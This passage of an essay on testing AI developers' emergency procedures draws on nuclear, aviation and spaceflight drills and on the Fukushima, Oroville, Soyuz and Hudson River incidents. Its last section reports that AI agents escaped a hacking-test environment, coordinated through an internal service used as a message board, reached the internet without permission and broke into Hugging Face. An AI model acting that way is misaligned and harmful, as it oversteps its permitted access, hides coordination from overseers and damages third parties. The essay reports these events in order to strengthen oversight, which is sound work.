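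Both exercises predicted the problems well but did much less to prepare the two countries, though nobody can say how they would have coped without them. Crimson Contagion ended only a few months before the pandemic, which was too little time to build factories for masks, but Britain had more than three years between its exercise and the pandemic. An exercise can therefore be a good way to find faults and still be weak evidence that an organisation is ready, so a safety case that cites one should also include what the organisation changed afterwards.

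### Why exercises flatter

Exercises usually make an organisation look better prepared than it is. The simplest reason is that people who know the date in advance reread the plan and keep their phones charged. Holding exercises during working hours can also inflate the results. Suppose a company can reach someone with authority within 15 minutes 95% of the time during a 40-hour working week, but only 60% of the time otherwise. An exercise on a Wednesday morning would suggest 95%. If thieves are equally likely to strike at any hour, the true figure is 68%, because most of the week falls outside working hours. The company can easily correct this by phoning its decision-makers at random times, without simulating anything else.

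Friendly scripts are harder to avoid, since the people who write the scenario often wrote the plan and tend to choose events it covers. Controllers may also drop hints when participants get stuck, because nobody wants executives to sit idle for an hour. It helps to have an outsider write the injects, or to take them from a hazard analysis, and to include at least one problem that the plan doesn't mention. Evaluators should record every hint as a failure of that step. If the simulated theft continues while participants hesitate, as in the example above, their delays also have visible consequences.

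An exercise rarely costs the company any revenue, so executives lose nothing by making the safe choice. Short real halts reduce this problem a little. Making the difficult decision smaller may help more. If the company's rules require a training run to stop automatically when an evaluation crosses a threshold, executives only have to decide whether to restart it, and engineers can test the automatic stop. But executives can change the rules, and several developers have already loosened theirs. An exercise is therefore better evidence that a company is able to stop than that it is willing to.

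Finally, organisations may not act on what they learn, as Britain's experience with Cygnus shows. After-action reports tend to arrive after everyone has returned to normal work. Each corrective action needs an owner, a deadline and a repeat of the inject that exposed the fault. The board or an outside reviewer should see which actions are overdue. Until the company has repeated the inject successfully, its safety case should assume that the step it tested will fail, as it did when last tried.

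## How do nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight validate emergency procedures?

In nuclear power and aviation, a regulator decides much of how realistic emergency exercises must be and whether the operator has passed. In American human spaceflight, NASA usually decides, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves. Nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight combine live tests with simulation and calculation because some emergencies, such as a broken cooling pipe at a working power station, are too dangerous to create for a test.

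### Nuclear procedures on a simulator

Reactor operators train on replicas of their control room, driven by a computer model of the plant. Plants also use these simulators to validate emergency operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions for an accident. A crew follows a draft procedure through a simulated accident while observers note where someone misreads a step, can't find an instrument or runs out of time. US guidance from 1982 also allowed cheaper methods, such as walking through the steps in the real control room without operating the controls. The plant's own staff do most of this work, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects it.

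American nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open and was letting water escape, but operators cut back the emergency cooling because a gauge reading led them to think the system was too full. Under the old procedures, operators had to identify the accident before acting. The new procedures are based on symptoms, such as pressure and temperature, and give steps for keeping the core cool whatever the cause. Similarly, a procedure for weight theft could have staff cut a connection whenever outgoing traffic from a machine that holds weights passes a set limit, and investigate afterwards whether anyone was trying to steal them.

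A simulator can only show accidents that its model covers. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the simulator used to train the operators could not reproduce falling pressure together with a rising water level, the combination that confused them. Validation on a simulator is therefore good evidence that a crew can carry out a procedure, but much weaker evidence that the procedure would control a real accident.

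### An exercise every two years

A serious accident would also involve people far from the control room. Appendix E to Part 50 of the federal nuclear rules (reprinted by the website CustomsMobile) requires each plant to exercise its emergency plan every two years, and state and local authorities exercise theirs just as often. For a conventionally licensed new plant, the first full exercise must take place within the two years before the plant gets permission to run above 5% of full power. A similar rule for AI would bar developers from training a model above some size until they had rehearsed halting the training.

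The plant sends its exercise scenario to the NRC at least 60 days ahead, and must avoid scenarios that participants could anticipate. Over eight years, the exercises must include an attack on the site, an accident that is severe from the start or escalates quickly, and one with little or no release of radioactivity, where the public needs no protection. Including the mild case is sensible because, without it, staff who order an evacuation every time would look well prepared.

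Some of the smaller rules would also suit AI developers. Nuclear plants test their communication links with nearby state and local governments every month. Staff may not use the time allowed for declaring an emergency to try to repair the plant and so avoid declaring one. At an AI developer, a limit on repeat evaluations, like the one in the planted-result exercise, would serve the same purpose as the second rule.

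A fair amount of the response in these exercises is simulated. Under the NRC's current inspection procedure, *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), repair teams go to the right part of the plant but don't operate the real equipment. They don't have to put on protective clothing if they can show where they would get it and how to wear it. In an exercise about an armed attack, participants may talk through some of the response at a table. NRC staff also practice, typically taking part in four full-scale exercises a year.

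During an exercise, NRC inspectors evaluate the plant and FEMA evaluates the authorities outside it. The inspectors don't disclose the weaknesses they notice until the plant has finished its own critique, so they also learn whether the plant can find its own faults. They can treat a hint that hides a participant's mistake, or an outdated phone list that delays a warning, as a possible violation. If a plant tests people on a scenario they recently practised, the NRC may ask for another exercise.

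The inspectors are also told not to assume that a plant has fixed a weakness just because one well-drilled team succeeded once. So if an AI developer repeats a failed step until someone succeeds, it should then test the step again with a different shift.

### A score for drills

Between these inspections, the NRC tracks how often a plant's staff are correct and on time in classifying an emergency, notifying the authorities, and recommending measures such as evacuation. The drill and exercise performance indicator is their success rate over two years, mostly from drills. At 90% or above, the plant handles its own corrective actions. Below 90%, the NRC increases its oversight, and below 70%, it gets involved in the corrections.

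The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) explains where these thresholds came from. NRC staff reviewed inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 and estimated that the reports covered about 1,410 opportunities to perform one of these tasks, with 51 failures, a success rate of 96%. However, the staff assumed that each exercise contained ten opportunities and that inspectors would have reported any significant problem, so they counted an opportunity as a success if no problem was reported.

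To allow for normal variation, the staff took the square root of the success rate, got 9.7 percentage points, and subtracted this from 96%. They then rounded the result up to 90%. The NRC admits that this may not be rigorous. In fact it makes no sense, because the square root of 96 is about 9.8 and the square root of 0.96 is about 0.98, so the answer depends on whether one writes the rate as a percentage or a fraction. For n independent opportunities with a success rate s, the usual formula is

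$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The NRC expected a typical plant to have about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over two years, which gives its score a standard deviation of only 1.7 percentage points. An average plant would fall below 90% by chance less than once in a thousand two-year periods, so a score that low is a serious warning. A high score is less informative, because a plant that failed twice as often as the average would still score at least 90% about nine times in ten.

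A plant can also raise its score by holding more drills. The NRC accepted this because it wants a plant that is getting worse to practice more. It was more concerned that a plant might coach one team through "dress rehearsals" and count only that team's results, so it added a second indicator for participation. The targets are that at least 80% of key emergency staff take part in drills that count, and that they succeed at least 90% of the time. An AI developer that reports its drill results should give both figures. The NRC has been reviewing its performance indicators, but its July 2026 inspection procedure still uses the drill indicator.

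### The emergency core cooling dispute

Simulators and exercises both rely on the reactor behaving as computer models predict. In the early 1970s, it became clear that nobody had properly checked one of the most important predictions, that emergency cooling would work after a large pipe break. In a water-cooled reactor, most of the water would escape or boil away within seconds of such a break, and an emergency system would have to flood the core before the fuel overheated. Engineers in Idaho tested this at "semiscale" in 1970 and 1971, using a small vessel with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. According to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation, steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the broken pipe.

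The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, replied that the small vessel was too unlike a real reactor to prove much. That was a fair point, but the AEC had no realistic test showing that the system worked. At public hearings that ran from January 1972 into 1973, critics from the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned the government's experts, some of whom turned out to share the critics' doubts.

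The AEC let reactors keep running, but in December 1973 it issued rules that required deliberately pessimistic safety calculations. Analysts had to add 20% to a standard estimate of the heat from fuel after shutdown. They also had to assume that any emergency water injected while steam could still sweep it out of the vessel was lost.

Better evidence came from the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho that engineers built for accident experiments. In December 1978, while the reactor was running, they opened fast valves to simulate a large pipe break. Analysts had calculated the outcome beforehand, so they couldn't adjust their model to fit the result. The metal tubes around the fuel reached about 520°C, below the regulatory limit of 1,204°C. They stayed cooler than predicted because water briefly returned to the core earlier than expected.

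LOFT had only about a sixtieth of the power of a large commercial reactor, and the temperature sensors on its fuel tubes may have helped cool the tubes. In the 1980s, German engineers studied the effect of scale using a full-size vessel without fuel. They found that emergency water could run down the side of the vessel away from the break, which a narrow test vessel hardly allows. The semiscale tests had therefore made the emergency cooling system look worse than it was. In 1988 the NRC let plants use realistic calculations if they accounted for the uncertainty, and in 2026 it proposed further changes to the cooling criteria.

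Dozens of reactors operated during the seven years between the failed tests and the first LOFT result. The cooling systems were apparently better than critics feared, but nobody could have known that in 1971. It was reasonable to run the reactors on pessimistic assumptions in the meantime, although it took a public fight to get those assumptions adopted.

An AI developer can copy the best part of LOFT with little effort by writing down, before a drill starts, how long it expects each step to take. Its estimates for the steps it can't test deserve more trust if these predictions hold up in several different drills, and very little if the predictions are wrong by a factor of five.

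### Ninety seconds to leave an aircraft

Under US and European rules, the maker of an airliner with more than 44 seats has to show that a full load of people can evacuate within 90 seconds. The demonstration takes place in darkness, with only the emergency lights on and no more than half the exits working, and the participants don't know which ones. Bags and blankets lie in the aisles, and some participants carry dolls to represent infants. Makers may instead combine analysis with smaller tests if the regulator agrees that the data are equivalent.

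Airbus tested the evacuation of its A380, the largest passenger aircraft, in Hamburg in March 2006. *'Over in a Flash'* (Rosenkrans, 2007) reports that 873 people left the aircraft in 78 seconds, with about 11 passengers a second going down the slides. They used eight of the 16 exits, according to AviationPros, and Airbus had said that getting 650 people out in 90 seconds would have been enough. *A380 successful evacuation trial* (2006) records that European and American authorities accepted the result and set the maximum at 853 passengers, the number in the test. *Full-Scale Insights (Expanded Version)* by Rosenkrans (2008) describes how Airbus filmed the evacuation from above and later drew lessons for cabin crews from the videos.

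CBS News' *Jumbo Jet Evacuation Drill Injures 33* counted one broken leg and 32 minor injuries in the test, or about one participant in 26. The Los Angeles Times' *32 Hurt in Airbus Test Evacuation* gave a total of 32, including the broken leg, and quoted an Airbus spokesman who called the number normal for a trial of this size. A 1991 test of another airliner, the MD-11, left a woman paralysed. Such injuries are a good reason to use analysis instead where it works.

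The A380's evacuation test, like a single passed drill, would prove almost nothing if only the pass were recorded. The measured time is more informative because it shows that Airbus had 12 seconds to spare, but a single run doesn't show how much the time would vary with another crew or other passengers.

The most common criticism is that the participants are unlike real passengers. Kieran Daly, a journalist who took part in Hamburg, reported that Airbus drew half its volunteers from its own staff and half from local gyms. The rules required a minimum share of women and of people over 50, but not small children or people who can't walk unaided. Nobody was breathing smoke or looking for a family member. But Daly also noted that airlines planned to carry far fewer people than the maximum, and he had little doubt that a typical load of 450 to 550 could get out in time.

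In aircraft evacuation experiments in the late 1980s, Helen Muir, a psychologist at Cranfield in Britain, and her team made volunteers behave less politely by paying a bonus to the first half of them to get out. People pushed, climbed over seats and jammed in narrow gaps. An AI developer could similarly pay sales staff in a shutdown exercise a real bonus for every hour the service stays up, so that they have a reason to argue with the person ordering the shutdown.

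A real evacuation in January 2024 went well, but it was very different from the demonstration. Japan Airlines flight 516, an Airbus A350, hit a coast guard aircraft while landing at Haneda airport in Tokyo and caught fire. Five of the six people on the smaller aircraft died, but all 379 on the airliner survived. Only three of the airliner's eight exits were usable, and the crew shouted and used megaphones because the announcement system had failed. According to the airline, the captain was the last to leave and reached the ground 18 minutes after landing.

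Comparing the 18 minutes at Haneda with the 90 seconds allowed in a demonstration is misleading, because the demonstration clock starts when the crew receives the signal to evacuate. At Haneda the crew first had to find out which doors did not open onto a fire, and the captain checked the cabin before he left. The passengers had that much time because the fire took several minutes to spread through the cabin, and it helped that most of them left their bags behind.

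The 90-second test is good for comparing aircraft under the same conditions, but it doesn't predict how long a real evacuation will take. Similarly, a drill that times how long it takes to disconnect a cluster after the order is given doesn't predict how long that will take in a real emergency.

### Escaping from a rocket

On January 19, 2020, SpaceX launched a Crew Dragon capsule carrying two mannequins on a Falcon 9 rocket that it was prepared to destroy. About 85 seconds after launch, while moving faster than sound, the capsule fired its eight escape engines and pulled away. The rocket broke up and exploded, and the capsule came down in the Atlantic under its parachutes. NASA, which was paying for the capsule's development, reviewed the results before its astronauts first flew in a Crew Dragon four months later.

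This tested the escape itself about as realistically as possible. It was a weaker test of the trigger, because SpaceX had set the escape to begin at a chosen point in the flight of a healthy rocket. It also covered only one point in the ascent, so engineers still relied on calculation for most of the others.

SpaceX may have learned more from an earlier accident on the ground. In April 2019 a capsule exploded at Cape Canaveral just before a test firing of its escape engines. Propellant had leaked past a valve into the lines that pressurise the system, and SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that stay sealed until the engines are needed. The same capsule had flown to the space station and back a month earlier, but that flight did not reveal the weakness because it never used the escape engines.

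NASA did not require an in-flight test. Boeing, which was building a capsule for the same programme, tested its escape system from the ground in November 2019 and relied on analysis for an escape during ascent. In the ground test, one of the three main parachutes failed to open because someone had not properly connected a pin. Live tests are particularly good at finding mistakes like this, since analysts normally assume the equipment is assembled correctly.

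NASA's Space Shuttle relied much more heavily on analysis. If a main engine failed in roughly the first four minutes, the crew might have to try to return to the launch site. They would wait for the two solid-fuel boosters to burn out, fly on to use up fuel, then turn the shuttle around so its engines pointed forwards and slowed it down. For a while it would fly backwards through its own exhaust. After heading back towards Florida, the crew would drop the fuel tank and glide to a runway.

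No crew needed this manoeuvre in the shuttle's 135 launches, and nobody ever tested it in flight. NASA considered testing it on the first mission in 1981, but John Young, who was to command the flight, objected. He is often quoted as saying that it would take "continuous miracles interspersed with acts of God" to succeed. Astronauts regularly rehearsed it in simulators, using models based on wind-tunnel tests and calculations. The rehearsals showed that pilots and software could fly the manoeuvre as modelled, but not that the real shuttle would behave like the model when it flew into its own exhaust or dropped a partly full tank.

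Young's objection was reasonable. The shuttle's designers had effectively ruled out a safe test years earlier by building a vehicle that could not fly without people on board. A test would have risked two lives to check a procedure that might never be needed, whereas SpaceX risked only a capsule and a used rocket.

AI developers can make the same mistake by keeping their most valuable weights on machines that also serve all their customers. A second cluster that can take over serving those customers costs money, but it lets developers rehearse disconnecting the first one.

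### What AI developers can borrow

Each of these methods has a rough equivalent at an AI developer, though nobody seems to have established how well the comparisons hold.

| Method | Who judges | What simulation or analysis has to cover | Rough equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating procedures on a simulator | Plant staff, with NRC inspection | How the reactor behaves | Following the theft procedure on a copy of the network |
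| Two-yearly nuclear exercise | NRC and FEMA | Repairs and radiation | Functional exercise with real government officials |
| LOFT | Government researchers | The difference in size | Predicting, then measuring, a halt on a small training run |
| Evacuation demonstration | Aviation authorities | Smoke, fear, less able passengers | Revoking a large group's credentials against the clock |
| In-flight abort test | NASA | Other points in the ascent | Disconnecting a spare cluster under full load |
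| Return to launch site | NASA, which also flew the shuttle | The whole manoeuvre | Disconnecting every customer at once |

These industries' biggest advantage is that their designs are stable. An A380 built in 2015 had much the same doors and slides as the one tested in Hamburg in 2006, so the test result still applied to it. An AI developer's drill results go out of date much sooner. Aviation authorities decide whether each change to an aircraft is large enough to require a new demonstration. A developer could list in advance the changes that would invalidate a drill result, such as opening a data centre or switching cloud providers.

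Shared scenarios would partly make up for the small number of drills each company runs. The NRC could estimate a success rate because many plants had attempted the same tasks. If twelve AI developers each ran the same weight-theft drill four times a year, they would have 48 results (illustrative figures). If all 48 were independent passes, the 95% upper limit on the average failure rate would be 6%, compared with 53% for one company's four passes. This would not show that any particular company's rate is below 6%, because one team could be much worse than the other eleven. A company with no results of its own should get very little credit for the average.

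AI developers could hire independent evaluators without waiting for a law to require it. An evaluator could approve the scenario, watch for hints, and keep quiet until the company had finished its own critique, as NRC inspectors do. The nuclear industry is moving towards lighter oversight. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), recent and proposed changes reduce its baseline inspection hours by 38%, which the agency justifies partly by the industry's improved performance. The NRC (2026) has also proposed letting every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, in which operators show they can perform the necessary functions instead of following a detailed standard plan. That approach would suit AI developers, whose systems differ and change quickly, but it makes the quality of the demonstration more important.

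Twenty-five years of measured performance may justify fewer inspections of nuclear plants. AI developers have no such record to point to.

A thief who has read a company's procedure can plan around it. A reactor or a fire can't, so a test of core cooling remains valid after its results are public. The closest nuclear equivalent to testing a procedure against thieves is the force-on-force exercise, a mock attack on a power station. The NRC has run these since 1991, and after the September 11, 2001 attacks it increased their frequency from once every eight years to once every three.

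The NRC will stop leading these mock attacks by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The plants will run them while the NRC observes and picks the target. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, argued that this will make the attacks more realistic because the plants know their own buildings best. That may be true, but a company that helps plan a mock attack on itself has a reason to leave out the approach that worries it most. An AI developer should give outside attackers its inside knowledge and let them choose how to use it.

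The NRC is also dropping labels such as "effective" and "ineffective" from the results of these exercises. Groom expects both sides to learn more if they think less about who won. That is plausible, and a company that wants to improve may well prefer results without these labels. A safety case still needs to state whether the defenders stopped the attack, so someone has to record the outcome even if it isn't announced at the debriefing.

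Less can also be made public where there is an adversary. The NRC sees the results of its performance indicator for plant security but does not publish them, because the details might help an attacker. AI developers could likewise keep the results of weight-theft drills from the public but give a regulator or outside reviewer the full record, including the route that the mock thief used and how long it stayed open.

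## What happened when untested safeguards were needed?

Operators of power stations, dams, spacecraft and airliners have had to rely on emergency measures that nobody had fully tested. Some of these measures worked and others failed. Investigators have reconstructed a few cases almost minute by minute.

### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety organisation, wrote that years of improvement had made the industry highly confident that operators could protect a reactor's core in any accident they anticipated. TEPCO, which ran the plant, had planned for emergency centres to assess the technical situation in complicated accidents and help the control room decide what to do, but it had not prepared for several reactors losing all their power at once.

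Unit 1, the oldest reactor, had an emergency cooling system called an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of water, condenses and runs back into the reactor without a pump. The tank holds enough water for about six hours of cooling. Because a broken tube could release radioactive steam, a circuit closes the condenser's valves if it detects a break. The circuit also closes them if it loses its own battery power.

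The Japanese government's investigation committee reports in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of its 2011 interim report, that the two condensers started automatically six minutes after the earthquake and worked normally. Operators stopped them eleven minutes later because the reactor was cooling faster than the rules allowed, then used one of them in short bursts. The power was on throughout. Nobody on the shift had operated the condensers before that day, and nobody had been trained to tell without instruments whether they were working.

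The earthquake had cut off the mains supply, so Unit 1 was getting power from emergency diesel generators. At about 15:37 the tsunami disabled both the generators and the batteries. The valve operators had been using was probably already closed, and the circuit closed the others completely or almost completely. The indicator lamps went out at the same moment, and nobody realised the cooling had stopped.

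Just over an hour later, a water gauge started working again for 14 minutes and showed the level in the reactor falling quickly. Engineers calculated that the fuel would be uncovered within about an hour. This was hard to reconcile with a working condenser, but nobody in the emergency centres at the site or in Tokyo noticed the conflict.

At 18:18 a few lamps came back on and showed two of the valves closed. The operators opened them and went outside to look for steam, but from where they stood the building hid the condenser's vents. They saw a little steam and then none. Fearing that the tank was running dry, they closed one valve again at 18:25. The shift supervisor phoned the on-site emergency centre about the problem, but he apparently didn't say clearly that the condenser was off, and the person who took the call believed it was running. As a result, the centre made no effort that evening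 to collect the batteries needed to lower the reactor's pressure so that the fire pump could push water in.

The committee thought that closing the valve at 18:25 made hardly any difference, because the condenser was barely working by then. It was more critical of the emergency centres. When it asked TEPCO staff what isolation valves do when the power fails, they all said they thought the valves would close, but they had not used that knowledge that evening.

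Around midnight, pressure in the containment, the steel vessel around the reactor, rose above its design limit. The site's manager ordered preparations to vent it, which meant releasing some radioactive gas to keep the vessel from bursting. TEPCO had installed a vent line years earlier but had written its procedures assuming that operators could open the valves from the control room. Workers now had to plan a route to the valves through a dark building. One team waited for nearby residents to leave, then opened a valve by hand after nine in the morning. A second team turned back because of the radiation, and staff eventually opened the remaining valve with a borrowed air compressor. The pressure fell at about 14:30, more than fourteen hours after the order, and an hour later hydrogen from the damaged fuel blew the top off the reactor building.

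Nobody detected that the condenser had stopped, which delayed the decision to find another way of cooling the reactor. With the vent, staff detected the problem and decided what to do, but needed most of a day to do it. Science Council of Japan (2017) lists both among the key issues in judging whether the operators could have prevented a severe accident.

### Oroville Dam

Oroville Dam in California, the tallest in the United States, has two spillways. The main one is a concrete chute with gates at the top. The emergency spillway is a long, low wall. When the lake gets too high, water flows over it and down a natural hillside to the river. A 1970 report gave the emergency spillway's capacity as 350,000 cubic feet per second, or about 9,900 cubic metres per second.

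In the early 2000s, outside groups argued that the hillside might wash away. The dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources, concluded in 2005, after a brief review, that the spillway stood on "bedrock that will not erode". But nobody had tested the spillway, because the lake had never reached the top of the wall since the dam was completed in 1968.

The Independent Forensic Team (2018), a group of outside experts, found that the geological evidence contradicted the department. A 1962 report had warned that weathered rock on the site would need protection wherever erosion was critical. In 2009 the department estimated how much material might wash away by assuming a soft layer three to four feet deep, although a table in the same study listed weathered rock as deep as 36.5 feet.

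On February 7, 2017, the main spillway broke at a flow of about 52,500 cubic feet per second. It had carried about 160,000 twenty years earlier, so a successful test at three times the flow had not guaranteed that it would still work. Managers could keep using the damaged spillway, which might flood the dam's power station, or let the lake rise over the emergency spillway. By then, geologists and dam safety engineers had read the old files and argued strongly against using the emergency spillway. The executives sided with the operations staff, who worried about the power station. On the evening of February 10, they reduced the flow down the main spillway, although the water threatening the power station was already falling.

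The lake went over the wall the next morning. The flow peaked at about 12,500 cubic feet per second (350 cubic metres per second), or 3.6% of the stated capacity, but it cut deep gullies that moved rapidly uphill. FERC, the federal regulator of hydroelectric dams, confirms that the erosion threatened the structure's stability. On the afternoon of February 12, the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to evacuate. Staff opened the gates of the damaged chute until it was carrying 100,000 cubic feet per second. The wall held, and by evening the lake had fallen below it.

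Detection worked well because people were watching the hillside. The action failed because the emergency spillway could not safely carry even a small flow, and the decision to rely on it failed too. Once the lake was rising, the engineers found the warnings in their own files within a few days. A tabletop exercise on who would approve using the spillway, and on what evidence, might have led them to those files years earlier.

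### Soyuz MS-10

In the 1960s, the designers of Russia's Soyuz spacecraft aimed to make crew rescue possible at any point on the way to orbit. If the launcher fails early in the flight, a rocket-powered tower pulls the capsule away. After the spacecraft drops the tower, at about 115 seconds, smaller motors on the nose cone take over.

According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Emergency Escape Socket*, engineers flew two tests of the escape system from the ground in 1966 and 1967, and strengthened the nose cone after one test damaged it. They later lifted a test vehicle to 2.5 kilometres to rehearse an escape without the tower. The system saved two cosmonauts from a burning rocket on the launch pad in 1983, but in December 1966 it had fired by accident on the pad, and three people died.

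On October 11, 2018, a Soyuz rocket carrying Alexey Ovchinin and Nick Hague failed 118 seconds after liftoff, SpaceNews reported. One of its four side boosters failed to separate cleanly and hit its core. NASA relayed the Russian space agency's explanation that a sensor had been bent by less than seven degrees during assembly. The rocket had jettisoned its escape tower only seconds earlier, so smaller motors pushed the capsule clear.

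Hague told SpaceNews that the warning lights came on only after the capsule had escaped. Nobody on board had to recognise the failure or decide how to respond. The crew then followed procedures they knew well. In *NASA Astronaut Nick Hague 'Rolls with Punches' After Harrowing Soyuz Launch Failure*, Hague recalled that the crew had practised booster failures in a simulator that could not reproduce the physical sensations. Both men landed unhurt.

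Three years later, Hague said this part of the escape system had never been tested, according to The Space Review's *Risk, teamwork, and opportunity*. That conflicts with the account of the test from 2.5 kilometres. He may have meant that nobody had tested it in conditions like those of the real escape, which began at about 50 kilometres, from a rocket that was breaking up. If the earlier test took place as described, it showed that the motors and the separation could work in sequence, but engineers had to rely on calculation for the rest.

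All five steps worked, with one small fault during recovery. The list of numbers for the capsule's satellite phone did not include mission control in Houston. Hague estimated that this left his wife waiting an extra 20 minutes to learn whether he was alive.

### US Airways flight 1549

On January 15, 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The airline had a checklist for losing both engines, and the aircraft's designers had shown the regulator that the plane could land on water. The checklist and the designers' evidence both relied on assumptions that did not hold that afternoon.

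The checklist was for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to restart an engine. The airline's pilots had practised these high-altitude failures in simulators, but had covered landing on water only in the classroom. The designers had assumed the aircraft would be descending at 3.5 feet per second when it touched the water. After the accident, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tested this in a simulator and concluded that an average pilot without engine power was unlikely to meet all the designers' conditions.

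Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after a bird strike, when the crew had completed roughly a third of the checklist. Everyone survived, but the aircraft hit the water at 12.5 feet per second, which broke open the rear of the cabin and made the two rear rafts unusable.

The crew carried out every step successfully, partly by departing from the written procedure. Sullenberger started the auxiliary generator much earlier than the checklist called for, which kept electrical power on and preserved the computer protections that helped him control the landing. He also decided quickly. When the NTSB had pilots try to return to LaGuardia in a simulator, some succeeded by turning back immediately, but the one attempt with a realistic 35-second delay failed.

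Luck helped too. It was daylight, the river was calm, and the first ferry reached the aircraft within about four minutes. The aircraft also happened to carry rafts that the rules did not require for that flight, and about 64 people waited on the two front rafts instead of in nearly freezing water.

The landing is weak evidence that people can manage without a good procedure. The crew had never practised landing on water, but they had thousands of hours of practice at flying and dividing the work in a cockpit. At an AI developer, network engineers who change connections every day might improvise a disconnection equally well, but executives have no comparable practice at halting a training run.

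### What can such cases prove?

These cases can't show how often untested safeguards fail. A failure that kills people or empties a city usually leads to an official inquiry, but when a safeguard works and nobody gets hurt, there may be nothing more than an entry in a maintenance log. If inquiries cover failures r times as often as successes, a true failure rate p will appear in the published cases as

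$$f = \frac{rp}{rp + (1-p)}$$

If one untested safeguard in ten fails, and failures are nine times as likely to be written up (illustrative figures), half of the published cases will be failures. Nobody knows how much more likely failures really are to be written up, so nobody can work out the true failure rate from the published cases. The successes that become famous are also not typical, because people remember the ones that nearly went wrong.

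Crewed spaceflight is an exception, since a failed launch with people on board is hard to hide for long. A Soyuz designer told TASS that the 2018 escape was only the third launch emergency in the history of crewed Soyuz flights. All three crews survived. The emergencies tested different parts of the escape system, because one happened on the pad, one in the middle of the climb and one near the end. Even if they had been three independent trials of one system, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 63%. Confidence in the system therefore rests mostly on its engineering and tests.

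A single failure can still disprove a general claim, such as the claim that the rock at Oroville would not erode. One success also proves that a safeguard can work in at least one set of conditions. For someone assessing a safety case, the most useful part of an inquiry is its explanation of how the safeguard failed, because it suggests a possible defeater to look for elsewhere.

Inquiries also have the advantage of hindsight. The Fukushima committee acknowledged this and accepted that picking out the right information from so many reports would have been very difficult that night. Its judgement that staff could easily have noticed the failed condenser may therefore be too harsh, but its account of what they did and didn't know is still good evidence.

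### Three recurring causes

Unverified assumptions about conditions played a part in both failures and in the difficulties of flight 1549. Most would have taken little effort to check. GitLab's staff made the same kind of mistake when they assumed they would get an email if a backup failed. The table lists a possible check for each fault, although such checks are much easier to think of afterwards.

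| Fault | A check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|
| The condenser's valves close when the batteries fail | Cut the circuit's power during a planned shutdown, then ask the shift whether the condenser is running |
| The vent valves are hard to open without power | Walk the route in the dark with a portable compressor, and time it |
| The hillside at Oroville is soft | Compare the assumed depth with the old drilling records |
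| The engine checklist is too long for a low altitude | Run it in a simulator from 3,000 feet |
| The Soyuz phone list has no number for Houston | Call Houston from a training capsule, using only that list |

Another recurring cause is that an emergency often destroys the information people need to deal with it. TEPCO's staff had trained with a computer display of the plant's condition, but it was not working after the tsunami. Wrong information may have done more damage than missing information. At 21:19 on the first evening, staff received a gauge reading that put the water 200 millimetres above the fuel, and both emergency centres took it as a sign that the condenser was running. By then, the reactor had been without effective cooling for more than five and a half hours. An exercise can reproduce this problem if the controllers switch off some displays and feed false readings to others.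 In a weight-theft exercise, for example, they could delete the access logs for the relevant hours.

The third cause is common-cause failure, in which safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as a battery. At Unit 1, the loss of the batteries shut off the condenser, turned off the lamps that would have shown it was off, and disabled the valves needed for the main alternative. At Oroville, both spillways depended on the same poorly understood rock.

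A shared support also makes tests on ordinary days misleading, because the event that creates the need for a backup may also damage it. Suppose, for illustration, that a backup fails 5% of the time in ordinary conditions and 60% of the time in a flood, and that four out of five times it is needed are during floods. Tests in dry weather would show a 5% failure rate, but the backup would fail 49% of the times it was needed.

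## What have real emergencies at AI companies shown?

In most of the emergencies that AI companies disclosed in 2026, a company's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) got out of a test or training environment and into systems they had no permission to use. These emergencies involved no thief or alarming evaluation result, but staff still had to detect the problem, decide what to do, act, hold the safe state and recover. The events were also unplanned, so staff could not review the procedure just beforehand.

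### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The July break-in that Hugging Face analysed with a Chinese model turned out to have been carried out by OpenAI's agents. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explains that the agents were trying to solve a test of hacking ability in an environment meant to have no direct internet access.

OpenAI had several warnings. Around May 26, a team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

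The alarm worked on June 27, but the decision that followed was a mistake. The mistake is understandable because hacking tests normally produce activity that looks like an attack, and staff could not complete these tests if they stopped each one that looked suspicious. But OpenAI began only after the attack to define which agent behaviours require staff to escalate a warning.

The agents kept control of the service until it broke down late on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the service within hours and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

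Gruetzemacher's warning about relaxing containment before removing the threat applies here. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating, although on-call staff had noticed the message board eight days before the service went offline. As at Fukushima and Oroville, someone in the organisation had important information that didn't reach the people who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

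### From the attack to the shutdown

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

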